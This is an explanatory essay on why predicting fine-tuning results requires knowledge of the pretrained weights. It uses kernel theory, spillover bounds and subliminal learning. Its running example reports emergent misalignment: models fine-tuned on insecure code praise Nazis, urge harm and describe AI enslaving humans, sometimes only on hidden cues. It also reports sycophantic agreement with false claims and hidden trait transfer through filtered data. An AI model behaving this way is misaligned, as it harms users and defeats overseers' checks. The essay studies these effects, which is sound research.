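# Why predicting the results of fine-tuning requires knowledge of the pretrained model

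## Fine-tuning, prediction and the argument in outline

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a smaller, more targeted set of examples or rewards. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into a chat assistant, a coding tool or a medical classifier. They would like to predict what a given round of fine-tuning will do, but mostly they find out by running it and testing the result. Fine-tuning tends to change a network only slightly, and small changes are often easy to treat mathematically, so a simple theory of fine-tuning may be possible even while the original training is poorly understood. According to one argument, however, even an exact theory could not predict the result without facts about the pretrained network, and those facts are hard to obtain.

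### From θ0 to θ1

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, together denoted θ. Given any text, it returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and trains the model on an enormous body of text. At each step, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This lowers the loss, a number that is large when the model assigns the actual text a low probability. θ0 denotes the weights at the end of pretraining, and the model with these weights is called the pretrained model, or base model.

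Such a network can continue any sort of text, from maths papers to Reddit threads. To turn it into an assistant, developers use supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with the responses they want and run the same procedure on the responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward (for example, based on whether code passes its tests), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Both methods produce new weights, θ1. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, usually involves several of these stages in a row, so θ0 means the weights just before the round of fine-tuning in question. For example, when outside researchers fine-tune GPT-4o, their θ0 is already instruction-tuned because OpenAI had made the model into an assistant.

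All of this fits on one line:

θ1 = T(θ0, D, s)

T is the training procedure with its settings, D is the data or the rewards, and s is the random seed, which fixes, for example, the order of the examples. Predicting fine-tuning means saying something true about the fine-tuned weights θ1, or the behaviour they produce, without running T. The developer chose T, D and s and can inspect all three, but the pretrained weights θ0 are a list of billions of numbers produced by an earlier training run.

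### What one may want to predict

A prediction about fine-tuning can be about the model's score on the trained task, measured on fresh examples of the same kind. It can also be about the model's behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, where any change the developer did not intend counts as spillover. Or it can be about which weights and activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes for an input) change, and by how much.

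Even a perfect forecast of how well a model will learn its fine-tuning task can miss other changes in its behaviour. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model, on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so the assistant in the data always agreed. After training, the model was better at these problems and at modular arithmetic, which the data never mentioned explicitly. It also became more likely to confirm users' false claims about capital cities and medicine.

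Internal change also matters because the next round of fine-tuning acts on the weights, and two networks can have different weights even if they give the same answers to every test question.

### The insecure-code experiment

The running example is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful or flawed examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in February 2025, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how they found it. They assembled 6,000 examples, each a request for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, followed by code with a security hole. Evans, a member of the team, explains in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the users in the data come across as novices and the responses never disclose the flaw. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on these examples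 and then asked it open-ended questions about its wishes, about humans and AI, and about what to do when bored. Some answers praised the Nazis, some recommended electrocution as a cure for boredom, and some described AIs enslaving humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, and on a larger set, 5.9% were. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

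Several comparisons narrow down the cause. When the team removed the security holes from the data, the misalignment disappeared, so training on code is not enough to produce it. The misalignment almost disappeared when the users in the data asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as a class on computer security, even though the code was just as insecure. The team also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. Unlike that model, the insecure-code model mostly refused harmful requests and gave its malicious answers to harmless ones.

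*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) has since corrected the finding from one of these controls. It showed that GPT-4.1, after training on the data with the stated reasons, does give misaligned answers when the test questions contain cues from the training prompts. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful-assistant chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 25.0% were when it was instructed to answer in the form of a Python string.

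The same data affected models differently. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo, absent in GPT-4o mini unless the question asked for code, and stronger in GPT-4.1. Base models also showed it, and did so more than instruction-tuned models when the team tested both with code-like prompts. Results varied in later replications too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a drop in alignment in all four models it tested, two from OpenAI and two large Qwen models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which covered four open model families from 4 to 671 billion parameters, found the effect in some models but not others. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), though this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

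It seems well established that fine-tuning can cause misalignment, but the size of the effect in a given model is much less certain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of prompts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few aligned examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but traced most of this apparent cure to the length of the responses.

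The team discovered emergent misalignment by accident while studying what models report about themselves. The model fine-tuned on insecure code rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40, and the alignment score led the team to investigate further. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers who did not know the outcome how surprising various results would be. The respondents rated the actual results "highly surprising", according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. The survey was small, but it is a fair answer to people who later called the result obvious. Evans also says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no theoretical model that had implied the result.

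### Why a small change looks easy

The surprise was reasonable. Fine-tuning uses many orders of magnitude less data than pretraining. According to a popular view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training adds little beyond bringing that knowledge to the surface. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that an early statement of the view had the right intuitions for the wrong reasons. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* defines the view precisely as the claim that pretrained models drastically reduce the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task.

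Two different hopes grow out of this. One is that a small change should leave unrelated behaviour alone. Emergent misalignment counts heavily against that, and Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that, for a least-squares objective, spillover cannot fall below a bound set by the overlap between the directions in weight space that matter for the trained inputs and for the others. The more modest hope is that a small change, harmless or not, should be easy to theorize. This one has real mathematics behind it. Write f(x; θ) for the model's output on an input x. If θ1 lies close enough to θ0, then

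f(x; θ1) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0) · (θ1 − θ0)

where ∇f(x; θ0) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each weight changes. The whole tangle of the network has dropped out of the form of the equation, which is now a straight line. But it has not gone away: it sits in the coefficients, f(x; θ0) and ∇f(x; θ0), and both are properties of the pretrained model.

### The premises

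The argument generalizes from that equation. Its parts come from separate literatures, and put together they run as follows.

1. A correct theory of even the simplest fine-tuning takes properties of θ0 as inputs.
2. Those properties differ between pretrained models in ways that change the result, and the pretraining data, the architecture and the pretraining loss do not reveal the differences.
3. Nobody can at present derive those properties or describe them compactly.

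Hence prediction of fine-tuning is limited by knowledge of the pretrained model.

The result of fine-tuning, T(θ0, D, s), depends on the starting weights θ0 because the data D does not determine the final weights θ1 by itself. D constrains the outputs only on the trained inputs, and in a large network a vast number of weight settings meet those constraints but give different outputs elsewhere. Which of them training reaches depends on where it started. A marble released in a bowl, by contrast, comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, so one can predict its resting place without knowing its starting point. The starting weights matter even in models simple enough to solve exactly. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the error on new examples for diagonal linear networks, about the simplest networks that still learn features, and finds that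 the relative scale of the starting weights plays a crucial role. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats fine-tuning as regression with a kernel, a table of inner products between the model's gradients at θ0. It also notes that real fine-tuning does not always behave linearly, but it is hard to see why knowledge of θ0 would matter less where the linear theory fails.

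*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence that the hidden differences matter. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, giving each city only as a string of characters. The runs differed only in the random seed, and their final losses lay within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning problem used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test problems mixed the two. Accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 across the models. Pretraining loss predicted this accuracy poorly. Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, only 2 were among the 15 that generalized best. These are small models trained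 on a toy world, and the sevenfold range may not carry over to large models. The GPT comparisons above do involve large models, but the models compared differ in size, data and post-training all at once, so the comparisons cannot isolate what θ0 contributes.

A forecaster who knew only the recipe could still have predicted most of these runs correctly by always guessing that the model would not generalize, since 216 of the 278 did not. This prediction uses no knowledge of any particular θ0. But it requires a population of similar models that someone has already fine-tuned, and nobody has one at the scale of GPT-4o. It is also wrong about the 62 runs where the model did generalize, which are the ones anyone would want to identify.

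The argument assumes that the inputs cannot yet be derived. Although optimistic, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls present understanding "primitive" and says theory plays little role in the daily practice of training. Evans told 80,000 Hours that methods for looking inside a network are not yet good at determining whether it is aligned, and that part of the variation in emergent misalignment across models remains unexplained. This premise is the most likely to become false, since it describes a young science in 2026.

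Not knowing the pretrained model limits how well one can predict the results of fine-tuning, and it limits some predictions more than others. In Yang and Park's experiment, the median run scored 0.89 on new problems of the kind used in training, and runs that never generalized to other kinds of input did as well on these problems as runs that did. One could have forecast that score knowing almost nothing about the individual model, but behaviour on other kinds of input depended on the particular θ0.

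### Four grades of knowledge

"Knowledge of the pretrained model" can mean several things, and one of the city models makes a plain example.

- **Running** the model means executing it: one enters two cities and reads off the distance it gives.
- **Measuring** means computing chosen internal quantities, for instance the 128 activations that the model produces for each city after its fifth layer.
- **Summarising** means having a short description that suffices for prediction. "The activations form a single map of the world, with the Americas in the right place" might be one. Someone who had that sentence could guess, without touching the weights, that training on angles would carry over to mixed problems.
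- **Understanding** means knowing why this run formed such a map and its neighbour did not. Yang and Park recombined the starting weights of ten runs with one another's data orders, and a run's original score predicted neither how its starting weights nor how its data order would do in other combinations.

The importance of the conclusion depends on how much someone must know about the pretrained model to predict the results of fine-tuning. If being able to run the model is enough, the conclusion matters very little, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune a copy and look at the results. But that is more a trial run than a prediction, and it covers only the questions that somebody thinks to ask. For example, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions,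 but it gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

If measuring the pretrained model is enough, the limit is real but mild. It restricts OpenAI much less than outsiders, who can fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface but cannot see its activations. There is some evidence for this position. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) both use activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict part of the misalignment that follows. If prediction requires a summary of the pretrained model, the limit also restricts developers, who have no such summary of any large model. If it requires understanding the pretrained model, a predictive theory of fine-tuning has to wait for a theory of pretraining, even if the equations for how fine-tuning changes the model turn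 out to be simple.

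## The kernel in an exactly linear theory

If the linear equation for fine-tuning held exactly, however far the weights moved, the results would be about as easy to predict as they could be. One formula, derived in a few lines of algebra, would give the result of any round of fine-tuning. Real fine-tuning comes close to this only under some conditions.

### Deriving the formula

Let the model return a single number for each input x, such as a score for how harmful its reply is. Write f0(x) for that number before fine-tuning, g(x) for the gradient ∇f(x; θ0), and Δ for the change in the weights, θ − θ0. Exact linearity then means

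f(x) = f0(x) + g(x) · Δ

The fine-tuner chooses m training inputs, together called X, and a target for each, together called y. Training is gradient descent on the squared loss, half the sum of the squared differences between outputs and targets. Take one step on one example x′ with target y′. The gradient of the loss is the error f(x′) − y′ multiplied by g(x′), so a step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η (f(x′) − y′) g(x′). By the linear equation, the output on any other input x then changes by

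−η (f(x′) − y′) g(x) · g(x′)

The product at the end is the kernel:

K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

To compute the kernel, one multiplies the gradients of the outputs on x and x′ weight by weight and adds up the products. If the kernel is large and positive, training on x′ moves the output on x in the same direction as the output on x′. If it is zero, the output on x does not change, and if it is negative, the output on x moves in the opposite direction.

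Every later step also adds multiples of the training gradients to Δ, so the final Δ is a combination of g(x1), …, g(xm) with m unknown coefficients. If training continues until the outputs match the targets, there are also m equations, one for each training input. Solving them and putting the result back into the linear equation gives

f(x) = f0(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f0(X))

The last bracket contains the pretrained model's errors on the training inputs. K(X, X) is the m-by-m matrix of kernel values between those inputs, and its inverse turns the errors into coefficients, accounting for overlap between examples. Multiplying these coefficients by K(x, X), the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs, gives the correction at x. The inverse exists as long as no training gradient is a linear combination of the others. Many other weight changes would fit the data equally well,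 but gradient descent from θ0 finds the shortest one.

According to *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023), this result holds when the output changes linearly with the weights and the gradients stay as they were at θ0. Training the network is then equivalent to kernel regression, a standard statistical method.

Of the four ingredients, X and y come from the fine-tuner, and f0 and K come from the pretrained model. The fine-tuner also influences the kernel through the choice of optimizer and output. With Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, early updates depend roughly on the sign of each gradient entry and not its size, and Malladi and colleagues show that the kernel then becomes g(x) · sign(g(x′)). Adding a new classifier on top of the model gives a different kernel from asking the model to fill in a blank in a prompt, even with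 the same pretrained weights. Because a language model returns many numbers at once, each kernel entry becomes a small matrix, and with a loss other than the squared one, the simple closed form no longer holds. Every version of the kernel still consists of gradients at the pretrained weights θ0.

The theory was first developed for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights. In that setting, the architecture alone determines the kernel, so one can calculate it without training anything. In fine-tuning, the kernel depends on starting weights θ0 that come from a long pretraining run. Someone who has the formula and the dataset but not θ0 cannot compute any entry of K.

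### Two models that behave alike and generalize differently

Two small models can show how much depends on those entries. Each has two weights, both zero, and outputs the inner product of its weights with its gradient g(x), so both models return 0 on every input. The first model's gradient on the input b is the second's gradient on the input c, and vice versa. A fine-tuner trains each model to return 1 on the input a.

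| Input | Gradient, first model | Output after training | Gradient, second model | Output after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| b | (0.9, 0.44) | 0.9 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| c | (0, 1) | 0 | (0.9, 0.44) | 0.9 |

With a single training example, the formula reduces to f(x) = K(x, a) / K(a, a), and K(a, a) is 1, so the outputs are the kernel values. Suppose a is a request for code, b is a question about what to do when bored, c is a request for code in another programming language, and the output measures harm. After training on a, the first model would be harmful in conversation but still write safe code in the other language, while the second would write harmful code in both languages but remain harmless in conversation.

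The two models had the same behaviour before training, received the same data, and underwent the same weight change, (1, 0). Running them before training would never reveal the difference between them, whatever the input, but computing three gradients would. So in this example measuring the gradients is enough, and nobody needs to understand why they have those values. For a model with billions of weights and endless possible inputs, the computation needed to measure the gradients becomes an issue too.

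Adding a second training example to hold c at 0 can cause a larger side effect than the one it corrects. In the first model, c was already at 0, so the new example changes nothing and b stays at 0.9. In the second model, the only weight change that satisfies both examples is (1, −2.05), which moves b from 0 to −2.05. Predicting this in advance again requires the kernel.

Two real networks can give the same output on every input and still have different kernels, and such a pair is easy to construct. Suppose a network has two layers and uses the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If we multiply all the weights in the first layer by 10 and divide those in the second by 10, the network still computes the same function, but the second layer's contribution to the kernel becomes 100 times as large and the first layer's becomes a hundredth of what it was. This is one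 way to see why the relative scale of the starting weights matters so much in the diagonal linear networks mentioned earlier. Pretraining is unlikely to produce such an exact pair, so the construction shows only that behaviour does not determine the kernel. How much the kernels of similar language models differ has to be measured.

### How much spillover a given kernel forces

The spillover bound of Awasthi and colleagues extends the analysis from single inputs to a population of inputs on which the model's behaviour should not change. A weight change v alters the output on x by g(x) · v, so its effect on the population is the average of (g(x) · v)². Linear training can only change the weights within the space spanned by the training gradients, called the fine-tuning tangent space. The tangent-space overlap γ is defined so that γ² is the smallest average effect that any weight change of length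 1 in this space has on the population. If γ is above zero, training cannot change the weights without changing the output on some of these inputs.

Define spillover as half the mean squared change in the output on the population. In the linear case the proof takes one line:

Spillover = ½ E[(g(x) · Δ)²] ≥ ½ γ² |Δ|² ≥ ½ (γ |r| / σ)²

E denotes the average over the population, |r| is the length of the list of initial errors on the training examples, and σ is the largest factor by which the training gradients can convert a weight change into an output change. The first inequality is the definition of γ, applied to Δ. The second holds because the weights must move at least |r| / σ to remove the errors. (The sketch in the paper loses the ½ partway through, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

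In the first toy model, with b as the whole population, γ² is 0.81 and the bound is 0.405, which equals the actual spillover. In the second model, γ² and the bound are both zero. But if the population contains b and c in equal parts, γ² is 0.405 in both models, and the bound no longer distinguishes them. The bound limits the total change in a population chosen in advance. Because everything in it is squared, it also doesn't show whether the change is for better or worse.

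The full theorem replaces the assumption of exact linearity with the weaker assumption that the gradients vary smoothly near θ0. It also assumes that no training gradient is close to a combination of the others, and that the initial errors are small enough relative to these quantities. Gradient descent on the squared loss, with small steps and run to convergence, then stays so close to the linear case that the same bound holds up to a constant factor. Theorists usually use the fact that the weights stay near θ0 to prove that training will succeed. Here it guarantees a side effect, because a model that has to fit the data while staying near θ0 has few directions in which to move.

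The guarantee weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because each new example adds a direction to the tangent space and γ² is a minimum over all directions in that space. In the first toy model, adding c, with target 0, to the training data makes the tangent space the whole plane. The plane includes a direction at right angles to g(b), so γ for b and the bound both fall to zero, even though the actual spillover onto b is still 0.405. The insecure-code data add thousands of directions, so the guaranteed minimum there is probably close to zero. The theorem therefore makes emergent misalignment less mysterious but does not predict it, and Awasthi and colleagues call for a more detailed study of real language models.

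The paper's own experiments use linear regression, a two-layer network, and a single attention layer with a small network on top. Each model was pretrained on inputs from two populations, A and B, then fine-tuned on between 8 and 100 examples from A whose labels had been changed. Spillover was measured as how far the outputs on B moved. In one series, the inputs in A and B lay near two six-dimensional subspaces, which shared anywhere from none to all of their directions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, average spillover in the attention model rose from 0.0062 when the subspaces shared no directions to 0.1493 when they coincided. The linear model gave similar figures, and in both models spillover followed the overlap computed from the gradients.

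A second series tested the rival idea that fine-tuning mostly affects inputs close to the training inputs. The researchers kept A and B centred on the same point but spread B out more and more widely, so that its points lay farther from those in A. Spillover increased, which refutes the rival idea. The increase is less surprising than it sounds, because the gradient on an input in a linear model is the input itself, so spreading B out also lengthens its gradients. The formula that Awasthi and colleagues derive for this case is proportional to the variance of B. Distance between inputs is therefore a poor substitute for the kernel.

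### Subliminal learning

In all these cases the training data had some visible connection with the behaviour that changed. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a form of spillover without such a connection, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An experimenter gives a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction such as to love cats, and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers. A second copy of the same model, the student, then trains on the remaining answers without seeing the instruction. When Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this with the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, the student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of its answers, compared with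 3.1% before training and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

Cloud and colleagues accounted for the effect with a theorem about a single training step, the core of which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate. Teacher and student both start at θ0, and the teacher has since moved to θ0 + ΔT. Let J be the table whose rows are the gradients, at θ0, of the outputs that the student will copy. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by J ΔT, and the student's first gradient step is proportional to

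Jᵀ J ΔT

The inner product of this step with ΔT is proportional to |J ΔT|², which cannot be negative. So the student's first step has a component towards the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects the copied outputs, whatever those outputs are about. If the teacher was produced by one small gradient step on some loss of its own, moving towards it lowers that loss for the student too.

Training the teacher on an input x changes its output on another input u in proportion to K(u, x). When the student is trained to copy the output on u, its own output on x changes in proportion to K(x, u). If both models started from the same θ0, these two numbers are equal, so their product is a square and the student's output on x moves in the same direction as the teacher's. If they started from different weights, the numbers come from different kernels and their product can have either sign. For example,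 training the first toy model on a took its output on b to 0.9. A second copy of that model, trained only to return 0.9 on b, returns 0.81 on a. The other toy model, which starts from different weights, still returns 0 on a after training on the same target for b.

The theorem covers only the first step. Zhang and Chen found in small networks that the student's performance rises as the teacher moves away from the common start, then falls once the teacher has moved too far. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the cat-loving teacher has the weights θ0 and an extra instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) helps to address this case by treating the instruction as roughly equivalent to adding a fixed direction to the model's activations. The gradients on the teacher's numbers carry a weak signal along that direction.

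The contrast between matched and unmatched models is sharpest in small networks. Li and colleagues trained a teacher to classify handwritten digits, then trained a student to copy only the teacher's extra, untrained outputs on images of random noise. The student classified 75.16% of real digits correctly if it had started from the same random weights as the teacher, but only 9.52%, about the rate expected from guessing, if it had started from different ones. But starting from the same weights is not always enough. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals and had the student copy only its outputs on handwritten digits. A narrow fully connected student acquired about 41% of the teacher's confusion, while convolutional networks acquired practically none, because very little of the teacher's change showed in the outputs on digits.

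The evidence from language models is more mixed. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated everyday instructions. A student from the same Qwen model gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting by training on those answers. A student from a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. But Nemotron was much worse at counting letters to begin with, so the two students differed in more than whether they matched the teacher.

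*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) makes cleaner comparisons, using versions of Pythia-160M, a small base model, that differ in their random initial weights, in the order of the pretraining data, or in both. A run counted as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student started from the same pretrained weights, 97% of runs succeeded, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When they shared only their initial weights from before pretraining, 47% succeeded, with a median gain of 6.0 points. When they shared neither initial weights nor data order, 19% succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points. So a common θ0 is not necessary, contrary to what the first negative results had suggested, but it makes the effect far stronger. Perhaps models pretrained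 on similar text have kernels that partly agree.

Tang and colleagues found that teacher-student pairs with the same weights had no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities. The signal in this apparent counterexample was hardly hidden, because the full list includes the probabilities of animal names. In a variant that kept only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

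The same researchers repeated the number experiment with weights saved at successive points of a pretraining run. Teachers from early in the run already had a near-perfect preference for their animal, but students with the same weights acquired little of it until later in pretraining, when transfer rose sharply at a point that varied from model to model. This fits the theorem, because sharing θ0 determines the direction of the effect, while its size depends on the kernel, which keeps changing during pretraining. Tang and colleagues could describe most of the variation by giving each saved model one number as a teacher and another as a student, and these numbers also predicted held-out combinations. However, they obtained the numbers by fine-tuning, so a forecaster would have to fine-tune a new model to get its numbers.

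### Why small weight changes are no safeguard

In the linear theory, keeping the weights close to θ0 gives less protection against spillover than a developer might expect. If every gradient were 100 times as long, all kernel values would be 10,000 times as large. That factor cancels out in the formula, so every output after training would be the same, but the weights would have moved only a hundredth as far. One therefore can't infer anything about behaviour from the distance the weights move without also knowing the gradients. In a network with billions of weights, a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the output.

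Penalizing the distance from θ0 does not avoid this. In the first toy model, a penalty strong enough to halve the intended change on a, from 1 to 0.5, also halves the side effect on b, from 0.9 to 0.45. When Awasthi and colleagues tried such a penalty in their attention model, the weights moved substantially less, but spillover was still large wherever the overlap was large.

With more than one training example, a penalty can also change which solution training reaches. In the second toy model, separating a from c required a large weight change because their gradients are similar. Under a penalty of the same strength as before, the outputs are 0.37 on a and 0.28 on c, where the targets were 1 and 0, so the model barely distinguishes the two. The spillover onto b shrinks from −2.05 to −0.12. The penalty preserves changes that many inputs share and suppresses distinctions that require large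 weight changes from this particular θ0.

Something similar may explain a result in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. With all weights free to change, the student named the cat 3% of the time. When they restricted the change in each weight matrix to rank 1, the simplest low-rank update, it did so 87% of the time. Explicit penalties also strengthened the effect. Students with rank-256 updates barely acquired the preference from 10,000 examples, but with a penalty they acquired it about as strongly as rank-8 students. Feng and colleagues hypothesize that a general preference for cats is a simple change to the model, and that constraints favour simple changes over memorizing thousands of number lists.

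Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when all the weights were trained, and concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of the low-rank method. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak with a single learning rate for all ranks, but it disappeared when they tuned the rate for each rank. With 500,000 examples, the preference also passed strongly to a student whose weights were all trained. Because they tuned for the strongest transfer, an ordinary training run may well produce a smaller effect.

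Feng and colleagues point to other research in which a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs kept harmful fine-tuning from causing emergent misalignment. But in their own experiments with preference data, a penalty of the same general kind made the hidden bias stronger. A developer who knows only how tightly a constraint holds the model to its starting point therefore cannot predict which effect it will have.

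## When fine-tuning is linear, and for how long

The kernel formula is exact only if the gradients stay as they were at θ0. In a real network, the gradients depend on the weights, so they change during training. The size of the formula's error depends on the pretrained model, the task and the length of training.

Evidence that forecasters need to know the pretrained model comes from experiments in which changing θ0 changes the result, even though the data and procedure stay fixed. In those cases, uncertainty about θ0 leads to uncertainty about the result. A failure of the formula is not enough evidence by itself, because it may only mean that the right theory is nonlinear.

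### Linearization and fixed gradients

Malladi and colleagues split the linear regime into two conditions. Linearization means that each step changes the output by about as much as the current gradient implies. With θt for the weights after t steps,

f(x; θt) − f(x; θt−1) ≈ ∇f(x; θt−1) · (θt − θt−1)

The other condition is that the gradients stay approximately fixed throughout training, so that ∇f(x; θt) ≈ ∇f(x; θ0). In any smooth network, a small enough learning rate makes each step approximately linear, because a smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. But the gradients can still change substantially over thousands of small steps. Each step then follows the kernel at the current parameters, which differs from the kernel at θ0.

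The researchers ran three tests:

- **Kernel regression.** They computed the kernel at θ0, fitted the training examples with it, and compared its accuracy with that of real fine-tuning. The kernel "solved" a task if it reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned performance.
- **Linearization.** They fine-tuned the network and put the resulting weight change into the straight-line equation. A task passed if the linearized model achieved at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning brought.
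- **Fixed gradients.** They computed the kernel before and after fine-tuning. A task passed if the average relative distance between the entries was below 2.

Only kernel regression is a forecast. The other tests need the fine-tuned weights, so they diagnose a run after it has finished.

Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. The limit of 2 looks lax, since a kernel whose entries had all doubled would presumably pass. Doubling every entry would not change the prediction, but changing the ratios between entries would, and an average distance does not distinguish these two kinds of change.

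### RoBERTa on fourteen tasks

The model was RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights and was pretrained to fill in blanks in text. The researchers turned 14 classification tasks into fill-in-the-blank problems. For example, they added "It was" and a blank after a film review, then compared the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". They trained on 16 or 64 examples per class and repeated each experiment with five random draws of examples.

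The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those also passed the other two tests and so showed kernel behaviour. The accuracies below are percentages for 16 examples per class and plain gradient descent.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Kernel regression | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 79.0 | 88.3 | 89.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 53.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
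| SNLI (does it follow, contradict or neither?) | 49.8 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| TREC (what kind of answer does a question want?) | 27.4 | 56.0 | 80.3 |

On TREC, the kernel fell 24 points short. More data narrowed the gap, to 15 points with 64 examples per class and 9 with 512. On MNLI, a task much like SNLI, more data widened it, from 6 points to 8 and then 11. So fine-tuning isn't always linear on a small dataset, nor does more data always make it less linear.

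Linearization failed more often than fixed gradients did. Fine-tuning on SNLI with the Adam optimizer raised accuracy from 49.8% to 64.6%, but putting the same weight change into the straight-line equation gave 47.2%, lower than before fine-tuning. The Adam runs on AG News, a task of sorting news articles by topic, were not linear either, although the kernel solved the task. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the learning rate with the best accuracy was too large for fine-tuning to stay linear, and that a very small one would have solved the task linearly.

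These failures are evidence only against the linear theory. All the experiments start from the same θ0, so they cannot show how fine-tuning a different pretrained model would have turned out.

### Tasks that are natural for a model

To explain the pattern, Malladi and colleagues define when a task is natural for a given way of pretraining. Their definition uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, which measures how strongly the loss on an example depends on that output when fine-tuning begins. A task is natural if this derivative shrinks to zero on every example as the network is made wider, with more activations per layer, and pretrained in the same way. An infinitely wide version would then solve the task from the prompt alone.

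They prove that if a task is natural and the network meets some technical conditions, fine-tuning satisfies both linearization and fixed gradients as the width grows. Intuitively, a model that can already nearly do the task needs only a small adjustment, which hardly changes the gradients.

A new classifier with random weights can never make a task natural, because its initial predictions are random however wide the network is. Consistent with this, on SST-2 with 16 examples per class, the kernel came within 0.7 points of fine-tuning when the task was to fill in a blank in a prompt. With a new classifier on the same pretrained network, the kernel fell 17.4 points short, even though the researchers first trained that classifier alone. The prompt for TREC was only a blank, a colon and the question, which may have given RoBERTa too little information about what belonged in the blank.

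This last explanation came after the result, and some of the other results fit it poorly. RoBERTa was well above chance on SNLI and MNLI before fine-tuning, yet the kernel did poorly on both. RoBERTa started near chance on RTE and on QNLI, a similar task about questions and answers, but the kernel could often solve them. Malladi and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

If the account is even roughly right, whether the simple theory applies depends on pretraining. Someone with the formula and the dataset could not tell whether to trust the formula without also knowing how the model handles the task. Part of this takes little compute to check, since measuring the push only requires running the model on the examples. But naturalness concerns a limit of infinite width, which nobody can observe. The researchers' check compared RoBERTa-base with RoBERTa-large, which is deeper as well as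 wider, so it did not isolate the effect of width.

### Keeping fine-tuning linear with a penalty

A developer can also try to keep training in the linear regime. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* does so by penalizing distance from θ0, and proves a bound on how much the fine-tuned network's outputs can differ from those of its linear counterpart. The bound grows with training time. It also depends on how fast the outputs and gradients change near θ0 and on the pretrained model's errors on the training data, so calculating it requires knowledge of the pretrained model.

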